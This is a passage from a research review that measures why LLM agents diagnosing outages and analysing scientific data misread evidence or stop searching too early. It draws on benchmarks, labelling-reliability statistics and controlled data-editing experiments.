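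*Cloud-OpsBench* makes the most detailed attempt to measure such gaps. It contains 754 faults injected into two demonstration systems, OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket, and stores the responses of twelve diagnostic tools so that every agent investigates the same incidents. For each fault, annotators listed the facts an investigation should establish, called milestones, and wrote a logical formula for which combinations of them suffice.

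In one case, traffic cannot reach a currency service because the rule that selects its running copies demands a label they lack. The milestones are:

- *M*₁: the service has no working destinations.
- *M*₂: the rule demands the label "production".
- *M*₃: the running copies don't have that label.
- *M*₄: the configuration file shows both the rule and the labels.

The formula is *M*₁ ∧ [*M*₄ ∨ (*M*₂ ∧ *M*₃)], where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Milestone Coverage measures partial progress by averaging the scores of parts joined by "and" and taking the highest score among those joined by "or". An agent that establishes only *M*₁ and *M*₂ scores [1 + max(0, ½)] / 2 = 0.75. The Evidence Closure Rate is the share of runs that satisfy the whole formula. Extra queries don't lower either score.

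Crossing closure with correctness separates two kinds of run that an accuracy score hides. The figures are shares of all cases:

| Model and system | Right answer, incomplete evidence | Wrong answer, complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 29.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 9.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 3.9% | 18.1% |

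GPT-5 was right in about 68% of cases on each system, so between 43% and 49% of its correct answers rested on incomplete evidence. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, more often had all the required evidence and still answered wrongly. This suggests misreading or faulty reasoning, but the measure can't be used to distinguish them because it covers only what the tools returned, not how the model interpreted it or reasoned from it.

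The annotators may have overlooked valid ways of reaching an answer, which would make some investigations look incomplete when they were not. A manual check of 100 runs labelled correct but incomplete found five such cases. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling error message or event without tracing it to its source. In the other 22, it had guessed before the evidence ruled out other causes.

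In one incomplete run, the agent saw a product catalogue's latency rise from about 2 to 4,004 milliseconds and correctly reported an artificial delay in the code. It never opened the source code, which contained a three-second pause, so an engineer would still have to find the line to change. But stopping early can be reasonable when an error message nearly always comes from the same fault. The closure rate measures how fully an agent has demonstrated its answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

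Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *OpenRCA 2.0*, across 11 models and 500 incidents. They annotated each incident by starting from a known injected fault and verifying its effects step by step, instead of reasoning backwards from the symptoms. Agents named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. So in roughly one in five of the cases where an agent named a correct service, it did not correctly explain how the fault had spread. Agents named the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases.

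Lu and colleagues compared the propagation graph that each agent reported, with links *E*, against their own annotated links *E*\*:

Edge F1 = 2|*E* ∩ *E*\*| / (|*E*| + |*E*\*|)

The score is 1 when the two sets of links match and 0 when they share none. Even in runs that named the right service, no combination of framework and model averaged above 0.67. The agent writes its graph at the end of the run and doesn't need a query to support each link, so a well-informed guess can score well. The Cloud-OpsBench measures detect incomplete exploration more directly because they count only facts that a tool returned.

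Lucky guesses also occur with problems other than outages. *DataTrace* (2026) documents them in a benchmark where agents trace an error in a data system back to its origin. The benchmark has separate scores for how much of the true path the agent covered and how much of the correct reasoning it reproduced. It derives the correct chain mechanically from records of how each dataset was produced, which removes much of the manual annotation.

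### How far to trust the labels

Agreement between labellers can look better than it is. When Lu and colleagues later applied their codebook to a second benchmark, two reviewers each accepted or rejected a sample of 180 annotations. They agreed on 97.2% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.53. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both reviewers accepted nearly everything, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 94%. That leaves 6 points in which to show any skill, and they gained about 3.

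The published figures fit only one breakdown, in which both reviewers accepted 172 annotations, both rejected 3, and they disagreed on 5. The kappa therefore depends heavily on the eight annotations that at least one reviewer rejected. A sample with so few bad labels gives little evidence of whether reviewers can recognise one. The kappa doesn't show that the labels are bad, and 95.6% of them were kept after a senior author settled the disagreements. However, accepting a proposed label is easier than producing it from scratch.

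The two researchers who wrote the codebook took the harder test of labelling runs from scratch. Working independently, they gave identical sets of codes to 144 of the 154 wrong ThinkDepth.ai runs. They had developed the codes together by reading failed runs, so newcomers with only the written definitions would probably agree less often.

A low rate of pass/fail disagreement between a model judge and people wouldn't show that the judge can tell misreading from incomplete exploration. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes had two model judges and human annotators assess whether agents handled fraud and data-leak tasks safely. The discrepancy rate is the share of tasks on which a judge and a human disagree. It compares only "pass" with "fail", so a judge and a human who give different reasons for failing a run still count as agreeing.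 It also leaves out tasks that the humans marked as impossible to assess, an option the judges didn't have. The human annotators could consult the judges' assessments, which may have made them agree more often.

If a judge's error rates are known, its counts can be corrected. Suppose it correctly flags a share *s* of the runs that contain a misreading and correctly passes a share *c* of those that don't. If it flags a share *q* of all runs, the true share is

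*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Kim and colleagues' judge found misreadings in 71.2% of runs, but its error rates are unknown. As a hypothetical example, if it caught 90% of the runs with misreadings and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean ones, the true figure would be 69%. If it instead wrongly flagged half the clean ones, the true figure would be 53%. To measure the real error rates, people would have to label a random sample of runs, including some in which the judge found nothing, without seeing its verdicts.

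Even a correct label doesn't show that the failure caused the wrong answer. Lu and colleagues checked 684 runs of unmodified agents on RCA100, a benchmark of staged incidents, for eleven of their twelve failure codes. Wrong runs averaged 3.29 different codes and right runs 0.71, and every code was more common in wrong runs. The overall average of 1.94 implies that about 48% of the runs were wrong and that about a fifth of the codes assigned came from runs that reached the right answer.

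An agent can misread a table and drop the idea before it answers. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that a long failed line of reasoning is harmless if the model discards it, so the number of recorded errors doesn't measure their severity. The gap between 3.29 and 0.71 may also overstate the effect of the failures. Hard incidents can cause both more coded faults and more wrong answers. Labellers who know the true path can also tell which runs failed and may search those more closely, though hiding the agent's final answer from them would reduce this bias. Riddell and colleagues had a model judge label 16 kinds of reasoning failure, and also looked for the ones that predict whether the answer is correct. Knowing which failures predict correctness is more useful for choosing what to fix than knowing which are most frequent.

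### From errors per step to errors per run

Most published rates give the share of runs with at least one misreading. If an agent misreads its data with probability *q* at each of *n* independent steps, that share is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The OpenRCA runs that Kim and colleagues studied averaged about 11 steps. ThinkDepth.ai with the Qwen model averaged about 45 rounds per run on RCABench. The table shows the result for both lengths, and for a short run of 6 steps:

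| Misreading rate per step | Runs with a misreading, 6 steps | 11 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 43% | 90% |
| 10% | 47% | 69% | 99% |
| 20% | 74% | 91% | over 99.9% |

If one agent misreads data four times as often per step as another, the share of its runs with at least one misreading is only about twice as high at 11 steps, and the two agents' shares are almost indistinguishable at 45 steps. The same 5% error rate per step affects 43% of runs in the framework with 11-step runs and 90% in the one with 45-step runs, so a framework that lets its agent investigate for longer can look much more prone to misreading even when the error rate per step is the same.

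The formula can also convert a rate per run into a rate per step. The five models in Kim and colleagues' study misread data in 66.9% to 79.5% of runs. If every run had 11 independent steps, these rates would correspond to about 9.6% and 13.4% of steps. The model with the highest rate would then misread data about 40% more often per step than the model with the lowest, compared with 19% more often per run.

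Steps in a real run are not independent, because a confusing incident can cause several misreadings and an early error can lead to later ones. Suppose that half the incidents are easy and cause no misreadings, while the other half cause them in 20% of steps. The average is 10% per step, but only 46% of 11-step runs contain a misreading, compared with 69% if every incident were equally hard. When errors cluster like this, estimating the rate per step from the rate per run as if steps were independent gives too low a figure.

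Rates per step also have a weakness, because they depend on what counts as a step. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* notes that merging a correct operation with a faulty one changes where the error is recorded, even though the model's behaviour is the same. If one framework handles two queries per step and another handles one, a 10% error rate per query becomes 19% per step in the first. Counting the separate claims an agent makes about its data, and the share that are wrong, would make frameworks easier to compare.

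Incomplete exploration can't be counted per step, because a later query may still fill the gap. It becomes a failure only when the agent answers. A longer run gives the agent more chances to misread data but also more chances to find the missing evidence, so an agent that stops early may do well on misread data and badly on incomplete exploration.

A yes-or-no count of incomplete runs also treats an agent that missed one fact the same as one that found nothing. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 and Qwen3-14B had almost the same average Milestone Coverage on OnlineBoutique (0.70 and 0.72), but GPT-5 left the evidence incomplete in 61% of its runs and Qwen3-14B in 45%. GPT-5 took 5.6 steps on average and almost never repeated a query, while Qwen3-14B took 14.2 steps and repeated about a quarter of its tool calls.

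## Finding out why an agent misread its data

Two agents can misread the same table for different reasons. One may have expected a particular answer before it opened the data, while the other may have worked from a summary that left out the key number. Both failures get the same label but need different fixes.

Reading the trajectory doesn't always reveal why an agent misread its data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) prove this for the closely related question of whether an agent's answer came from its data at all. For any recorded run, one can construct two agents that would both have produced it, even though only one would change its answer if the data changed. A grader who has only that run must give both agents the same mark. Telling them apart requires changing the data and running them again.

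Studies of agents suggest five causes of misreading: the agent lets an expectation override the evidence, collects a result but never uses it, doesn't know what a measure means, receives input that is too long or noisy, or works from a summary instead of the data. The evidence is much stronger for some causes than for others.

### Expectation overrides the evidence

In training, a language model learns which faults usually cause outages and which genes are usually active in which cells. This knowledge helps it interpret ambiguous data, but a model that relies too heavily on this knowledge will give the usual answer even when the data support a different one.

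Zhang and Li tested for this with 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published studies of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that determines the answer from the data. They then edited the data files in three ways and recomputed the statistic to confirm that each edit had worked.

One question asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1, because its activity in endothelial cells exceeds its activity in other cells by more than that of the other three genes. The edits were:

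- **Evidence preserved:** the researchers shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cell and donor identifiers, which leaves the statistic unchanged.
- **Evidence withdrawn:** they deleted PECAM1, so the data can no longer settle the question.
- **Evidence reversed:** they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data now support PAX7.

The agent received the same prompt each time and had no access to the web. Zhang and Li combined the results into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Let *a*(*E*), *a*(*W*) and *a*(*R*) be the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, *c* the correct answer, and *c*′ the answer that the reversed data support. Then

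EGA = Pr[*a*(*E*) = *c* ∧ (*a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*E*) ∨ flag(*W*)) ∧ *a*(*R*) = *c*′]

where flag(*W*) means that the agent stated that the withdrawn data could not support an answer. A correct answer therefore counts only if the agent also reacts to missing evidence and follows reversed evidence.

All 16 runs on the tendon question chose PECAM1 when given the original data, but only three met the full standard. Eleven chose PECAM1 on every version of the data. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing from the dataset and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

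Across the 18 questions, three Claude models running in Claude Code were right 95% of the time, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. They already knew most of the answers, scoring 83% with only the question and some background. When the evidence was reversed, they followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because shuffling the files changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

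The 41% figure partly overstates the problem. When PECAM1 is missing, the data still rule out the other three genes, so choosing it by elimination is reasonable if the agent has to choose something. About one in five correct runs fitted this pattern. Zhang and Li repeated the experiment with an extra option saying that the data were insufficient. Credit for the original answer then fell from 77% to 31% on withdrawn data, but only from 30% to 21% on reversed data. Accuracy on intact data did not fall. The answer format therefore explains much less of the failure to follow reversed evidence.

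To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, the researchers replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code. The data still supported the same answers, but the models could no longer use what they knew about the genes.

| Three Claude models, ten questions | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
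| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The models could analyse the data about equally well with or without the names, but they followed reversed evidence far more often without them. This is the best evidence for any of the five causes, because the names changed while the models, framework and underlying data stayed the same. Coding the names also removes other cues to meaning, so prior knowledge may not account for the whole effect. Agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of runs where they had known the answer without data and 57% of runs where they had not. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because stronger prior knowledge should have made them follow reversed evidence less often.

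A scientist might also have good reason to distrust data that contradict established biology. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that the gene RHO was most active in the eye's cone cells. It concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered that the gene belongs to rod cells, which is true outside the edited dataset. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types.

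The clearest sign of this cause in a trajectory is a correctly reported value followed by a conclusion that contradicts it, often with an appeal to general knowledge. Asking the agent how well the data support its answer can also help. After a reversal, only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer claimed full support from the data, against 84% of those that followed the new evidence. Many of the agents that kept the old answer had therefore noticed that something was wrong, and made their error when drawing the conclusion.

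A model judge may miss this if it has the expected answer. When Zhang and Li gave a judge the original answer without mentioning the edits, it scored a run that followed the reversed evidence above one that ignored the evidence only about 12% of the time. This rose to 83% when they told the judge to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis did not support.

The same experiment would work for outages. An engineer could swap the telemetry of two servers and check whether the agent's diagnosis switches servers too, or replace service names with codes so that a word such as "database" doesn't create expectations about the fault.

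### Results gathered and then not used

An agent can request a result, receive it, and then ignore it. If the result would have corrected an earlier misreading, that misreading remains in the answer.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this behaviour in more than 25,000 agent runs. The tasks came from eight scientific domains and ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, each in both a ReAct framework and one that uses structured tool calls. In the trajectories they labelled, agents ignored evidence in 68%, never updated a belief in 71%, and revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in only 26%.

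The labels cover a sample of the ReAct runs, because those contain written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first marked where the agent in each trajectory stated a hypothesis, ran a test, received evidence, made a judgement or committed to an answer. It then linked these items, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns. It counted evidence as ignored if it had no link to any later reasoning, and it counted an agent as never updating a belief if the agent never replaced a hypothesis with a revised one.

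In one example, Claude was trying to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. A tool returned 20 candidate structures, including the correct one. Claude commented on the list but then tried other structures one at a time, without using the list to narrow its search.

These rates are hard to interpret as error rates. They are measured per run, so they tend to rise with the number of tool calls. Claude, the best-performing model, tended to make the most calls and ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS. Agents also ignored evidence more often in routine computational work (82%), where the best agents came close to full marks on the guided tasks, than in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%), where they did worse. Many of the unused results must have been harmless. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct also has no reason to revise it.

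The labelling method probably inflates the count of ignored evidence. The annotating model had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, and evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing. Three experts checked 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels, but the agreement figures appear to cover only the labels and links it proposed, not those it missed. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about the rate, giving 88% for both Claude and GPT-4o in the text but 81% and 77% in a table.

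Lu and colleagues checked more directly whether agents investigating an outage followed up, in each round, the relevant services they had found in the previous one. In the same framework and on the same incidents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so at least partly in 54.3% of rounds and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 24.9%. Follow-up was more common in correct runs than in wrong ones. The measure depends on which services the agent queried next, so it misses results that the agent used only in its reasoning. Still, the difference between the models suggests that the model strongly affects how well an agent uses what it finds.

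An early hypothesis can also lead an agent to discount later evidence. Lu and colleagues found that the agent kept such a hypothesis despite conflicting evidence in 28% of Sonnet's wrong runs and 34.6% of Qwen's. Ríos-García and colleagues tested a similar effect by starting new runs from the recorded steps of earlier failed runs. When they included all but the last one or two steps, success fell to 12% or less in the tasks of identifying compounds and ions, but stayed at 40% or more in a task that involved building a machine-learning model. The inherited reasoning may have misled the agents, but the repeated steps could also have used up resources. In the ion task, for instance, every test uses some of a limited sample.

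A reader can check for this cause by finding the decisive result in the trajectory and searching the later messages for its value or the component it concerns. If neither appears again, the agent probably didn't use the result. If the value appears with the wrong meaning, the cause is something else.

### The agent does not know what the measure means

To interpret a table of readings, an agent needs to know which component each reading describes, what unit it is in, and what a missing value means.

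Confusing the two ends of a call is the clearest example in outage diagnosis. Lu and colleagues found this error in 43 of Sonnet's 50 wrong runs and 64 of Qwen's 104, making it the most common misreading in both groups. To find out whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to apply it, an engineer can ask it, outside the investigation, which service's delay a particular field records. A correct answer would suggest that the model knows the definition but did not use it during the run.

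Ríos-García and colleagues made a similar distinction by writing separate questions about the facts and the reasoning that each scientific domain required. Two of the three models effectively lacked the knowledge needed to plan chemical syntheses and to identify compounds from spectra. But reasoning ability was the strongest predictor of success overall, so missing facts explain only some of the failures.

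An agent that knows how a metric is defined may still not know what caused a particular reading. *Cloud-OpsBench* describes agents that inspected the relevant telemetry or code but blamed a shortage of resources when the cause was a busy loop or an artificial delay in the code. Any of these can slow a service, so the agent needs further evidence to tell which one did.

Some definitions can't come from training because they are specific to one system. The time-zone mismatch that Kim and colleagues found in OpenRCA is an example. A model can't determine which time zone a company used for its records unless the data or the framework makes it clear.

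Adding general guidance does not seem to help much. Lu and colleagues' safeguard showed the agent what data were available and prompted it to check its own reasoning. On the RCA100 benchmark, seven types of failure became significantly less common, but confusion between the ends of a call rose from 11.8% to 13.6% of runs. Lu and colleagues suggest that the safeguard helped agents collect evidence without fully correcting how they interpreted it. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents longer descriptions of their tools, including examples and limitations, but average scores changed by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in any environment. Neither experiment tested whether supplying one missing definition would remove the corresponding misreading.

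Similar problems occur in general data analysis. *DSAEval* (2026) is a benchmark of 641 problems based on 285 real datasets, in which agents write code and a report. Two model judges compare the work with a reference solution and score it out of 10. Across 13 models, the judges deducted points for problems in interpreting results or charts in 41.8% of imperfect runs and for problems in understanding the data in 39.2%, and a run could have both.

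Only 6 of the 8,314 runs received full marks, so almost every run counts as imperfect and the percentages include small faults in otherwise good work. They show what judges criticised rather than what made an answer wrong. The judges' reasons can also be unreliable. In one published example, the judge wrote that the agent's reported forecast errors did not come from its code, then wrote that the code had calculated them.

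### Long or noisy input

An agent with the right number in its prompt, among thousands of others, could still attach a value to the wrong row or base its conclusion on a larger but irrelevant anomaly. The first problem should get worse as the input gets longer, while a single noisy service can cause the second even in a short table.

The evidence for noise as a cause is stronger. Lu and colleagues found salience bias, or trusting the most noticeable anomaly, in 21 of Sonnet's 50 wrong runs and 34 of Qwen's 104. But these counts don't show whether the agent would have read the decisive evidence correctly without the noise.

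The evidence that long input causes errors is indirect. Wang and colleagues argue that processing large volumes of raw telemetry over many steps makes agents costly and unstable. Their framework, EviRCA, uses an ordinary program to detect and extract the evidence and calls the language model only for the final reasoning. Its higher accuracy is consistent with an effect of length, but the model also no longer has to write code, choose queries or detect anomalies, so the shorter input may not explain the improvement.

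Comparing run lengths doesn't make the cause any clearer. Lu and colleagues found that in ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen averaged 50.7 rounds in wrong runs and 43.1 in correct ones, while Sonnet averaged 38.2 and 30.5. A longer history might have confused the models, but a difficult incident would also take longer to investigate and be more likely to end in a wrong answer.

A controlled experiment would keep the decisive rows the same and add increasing amounts of normal telemetry around them. A second version would add the same amounts of telemetry but include unrelated anomalies. If misreadings increased with the amount of telemetry in the first version, length would be a cause, and any further increase in the second would be due to the unrelated anomalies. Wang et al. and Lu et al. compared whole frameworks or complete runs, so neither study can separate these effects.

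The trajectory may still show signs that long input caused the misreading. For example, the agent might quote a real value but assign it to a neighbouring row, component or minute. Rerunning the same step with only the relevant rows would correct an error caused by length, so if the agent still misreads a five-row table, long input is not the explanation.

### A summary replaces the data

A model can read its input correctly and still be wrong about the data when the input is a summary that someone or something else wrote. OpenRCA's controller runs this risk because it receives prose from the executor instead of raw output. The agent in Gopal and Krishnan's study created the same problem for itself when it wrote "very large fs reads" instead of the exact figures.

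Summaries can also be out of date. Zhang and Li edited values in their data files, but some files came with precomputed statistics that would still have shown the original evidence. The researchers removed these statistics so that an agent could not rely on them. A cached report in a monitoring system could mislead an agent in the same way.

The format of the data matters too. *DSAEval* compared agents that could view their own charts with agents that received only text. Average scores were higher with images in all 12 combinations of three models and four types of task, by 2% to 11%. The individual gains are uncertain, because only two of the 12 90% confidence intervals clearly exclude zero. The scores also cover the whole task, so they don't show how many misreadings the images prevented.

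A faulty summary is the easiest cause to check for because it doesn't require a new run. The check compares the raw tool output, the summary the interpreting model received, and the model's claim. If the summary contains the error or omits the information needed to avoid it, the summary is at fault. If the summary is accurate and complete, the interpreting model made the mistake.

### Which causes lie in the model

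Most of these causes involve both the model and the framework. The table lists a change that would test each cause. The test is informative only if everything else stays the same, and both versions need several runs because an agent's answers can vary from run to run even when nothing has changed.

| Cause | Change to make | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation overrides the evidence | Reverse the evidence or code the names | Mainly the model |
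| A result is not used | Repeat the result just before asking for the answer | Both |
| The meaning is unknown | Add a definition of the measure | The model for general knowledge, the framework for local conventions |
| The input is long or noisy | Provide only the relevant rows | Both |
| A summary replaces the data | Provide the raw output | The framework, and also the model if it wrote the summary |

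Expectations come from training, so they are mainly a property of the model, but the framework can strengthen or weaken their effect. Zhang and Li ran Claude Sonnet 5 in both Claude Code and Biomni, a biomedical agent. The model followed reversed evidence in 52% of 54 runs in Claude Code and 67% of 18 runs in Biomni. These samples are too small to establish a difference between the frameworks, but the failure was common in both.

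An agent can leave a result unused because the model doesn't connect the new reading to its current hypothesis, or because the framework drops the reading from the prompt or doesn't require the agent to respond to it. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the model, but that conclusion depends on how different their two frameworks were.

A change to the framework can reduce misreading even if the framework didn't cause it. Replacing the gene names with codes changed only the agent's input, yet it reduced an error that came from the model's prior knowledge. Similarly, a shorter table might help because the framework had supplied far too much data, or because the model handles even moderately long tables badly. Comparing several models on both versions of the table would help show which explanation is right.

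### Looking for the cause inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. They studied a related failure, in which the agent invents a page element. This resembles misreading returned values because the model acted against a correct list of available actions in its prompt.

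Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Many involved a plausible element, such as a search box, that the page did not have. The model seemed to have settled on a strategy that couldn't work on the website, much as Zhang and Li's agents kept an answer that their data didn't support.

The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe could partly predict whether the next action would be invented. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it ranked a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time.

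Altering the model's activity along the direction that a similar probe had found corrected up to 85% of invented actions, but turned 7% of valid actions into invented ones. At the original error rate, the share of invented actions would fall from about 33% to 10%. This shows that the direction affects the behaviour, but does not explain how the model arrives at the wrong choice.

Attempts to find the responsible parts of the model were much less successful. The best combination of changes to individual components corrected only 8.9% of invented actions, which suggests that many parts contribute. A standard method for finding interpretable concepts in the model's activity also revealed none clearly related to the error.

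When the researchers presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the probe's predictions became much worse and the correction lost much of its effect. The probe had therefore learned a pattern that was partly specific to how the framework formatted the prompt.

The researchers also could not identify one part of the prompt that always determined the action. Corrupting the list of actions often changed the agent's choice, but in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history. The same action could therefore depend on the list at one step and on the history at another.

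## Finding out why an agent stopped searching too early

A misreading happens at a particular step, so an investigator can change that step's input and run it again. Incomplete exploration has no such step, because the failure is a query the agent never made. The investigator has to work out which data the agent needed and then what kept it from requesting them.

### Long runs that miss the decisive data

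An agent can stop too early even after many steps. Lu and colleagues found that wrong runs were longer than right ones in ThinkDepth.ai and in every other framework they measured that investigates one step at a time. The gap was widest in Claude Code with the Qwen model, which averaged 62.7 rounds in wrong runs and 51.3 in right ones.

An agent can spend all those rounds in a small part of the data. When Qwen ran in ThinkDepth.ai, it made five trace-following queries in a row about once per run. Only 16.6% of its runs included a query about the resources of a named component, such as its memory or disk, compared with 82.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs in the same framework. If a fault shows up only in resource metrics, following more traces won't reveal it.

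Web research shows the same pattern. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 830 questions, using the same ReAct framework and search engine for each. The models searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which human annotators had marked the documents sufficient to answer each question. The agents searched 1.9 to 2.9 times as often in wrong runs as in right ones.

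For five of the six models, between 52% and 64% of wrong answers came from runs that never retrieved a sufficient document. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the figure was 48%. On the 366 questions where only some models retrieved a sufficient document, those models were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2% of the time.

Agents tended to find useful documents in their first few searches or not at all. After that, the failing agents kept searching with queries that didn't work, which Liu and colleagues describe as rational continuation rather than simply a stopping failure. On one question, which depended on identifying the author of a 2020 article, the choice of queries mattered much more than the number of searches. Kimi K2.6 guessed at later parts of the puzzle, tried 54 new angles in 90 searches and never found the author. GLM 5.1 settled one clue at a time and found the author in a run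 of 37 searches.

An investigator can therefore test whether an agent stopped too early by identifying the relevant data it did not query. The investigator can then often tell from the record whether the agent never considered the missing source, tried it and gave up, or assumed it knew what the source contained.

### Insufficient exploration in AgentGym2

In *AgentGym2*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 model configurations on 437 tasks in which the agent has to find some of what it needs. The agent uses online tools in 182 tasks, cleans and analyses data in 57, and identifies something from vague or partly wrong clues in 198 "deep search" tasks. A run ends when the agent writes an answer inside a special tag, or after 100 rounds. GPT-5 did best, solving 46% of the tasks on average.

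GPT-5 also labelled the failed runs, using a reference solution for each task. The label "insufficient exploration" covers runs in which the agent didn't look for the necessary tools, inspect the dataset or check relevant links, and so lacked essential clues. It accounted for 35.2% of errors in deep search and an average of 22.8% across the three kinds of task, just behind incorrect analysis at 24.0%.

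Nobody appears to have systematically checked the labels behind these shares. People agreed with a model judge 98.9% of the time about whether answers were correct, but that comparison did not cover why the wrong answers were wrong. The categories also overlap. An agent that accepts a clue without verifying it ("confirmation bias", 24.7% of errors in the online-tool tasks) has usually left relevant data unqueried too.

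In one task, the agent had to clean health statistics according to a README file and report how many countries and rows remained. The README said that some countries had been left out because their doctor numbers were missing or could not be inferred. The agent read this and deleted every row that lacked a doctor count, without first examining the missing values. Its output showed one table with 394 rows and another with none. Xi and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to the agent exploring the dataset too little and therefore misunderstanding the cleaning instructions.

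They also tested the agent with some of the searching done for it. On one subset of tasks they gave it information that had been hidden in files among irrelevant material, and on another they gave it the online tool it would otherwise have had to discover.

| Model | Information hidden in files | Information supplied | Tool not supplied | Tool supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 61.7% | 46.8% | 53.6% |
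| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.7% | 33.3% | 26.9% | 33.3% |

Supplying the information raised accuracy by 12 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Gemini. Some of that gain may have come from the agent no longer having to separate the useful information from the rest. Even with the information supplied, GPT-5 failed 38% of these tasks and Gemini 67%, so finding the data was only part of the difficulty.

### Settling on the first plausible answer

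An agent that has found one acceptable answer may stop looking for a better one. In an AgentGym2 deep-search task, a user wanted the title of a hand-drawn film in which a submarine with a glowing mouth devours fish. The agent searched for overfishing and penguins and found *Happy Feet*, which is computer-animated. It noted that it didn't recall such a submarine in the film and searched for the scene, but found nothing relevant. It later repeated the query, again found nothing relevant, and answered *Happy Feet*.

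Online shopping offers a more controlled test, because researchers can decide what the agent finds first. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated marketplaces in which exactly one product best meets the user's request. The hardest version has 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs when the store was neutral. When the store promoted other products and pushed the best one down the list, the agent failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying something that met the basic requirements.

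In a smaller store, Li and colleagues moved a single inferior product to a sponsored position near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Being easier to find can't explain most of the increase in purchases, so the product's position must also have affected how the agents compared it with the alternatives.

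An agent may stop too early because it settles for the first acceptable option. This is reasonable if the first results are representative of the rest, but in an outage they seldom are, because the most visible anomalies are often downstream of the fault. The sign of this cause is that the agent named the first serious candidate it found and ran no query that could have supported another.

Sometimes an agent mistakes the end of a stage for the end of the task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project. It wrote a hypothesis and stated what would disprove it, but ran no experiment. It stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds with the message "Ready for your next instruction". The omission is easy to detect because the agent's own plan listed the work it had left undone.

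### Guessing what the data contain

An agent may skip a query because it assumes it already knows the result. Roig read 900 trajectories by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks involving files and databases. He had tried using language models for the analysis, but the records did not always support their plausible explanations.

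One task required a total from a database with four tables. IBM's Granite 4 Small began by querying a table called "orders", but the table was named "enterprise_orders". It solved the task in 13 of 30 runs, using the error messages to find the right tables and columns. In the other 17, it either kept guessing column names or dropped the condition that limited the total to one region. When instructed to start with the tool that lists the database's structure, it solved the task in all 30 runs. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

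Unlike a wrong table name, a wrong guess about the values in a column often doesn't cause an error. Granite sometimes filtered for a region called "SW" without checking which region codes the database used. The query ran normally and returned 0, which the agent accepted as the answer. Zero was the correct answer to some questions in the benchmark, so the agent could only have discovered the mistake by listing the codes.

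DeepSeek V3.1 was much more careful, but not consistently. On the same database task, it listed the region codes before filtering in 27 of 30 runs and solved all 30. On a task with four spreadsheet files, it solved 20 of 30. In all ten failures, it previewed only a few lines of each file and guessed what the remaining values meant, for example by counting every region with "South" in its name as "South". The model could check values, but whether it did depended on the task and the tools.

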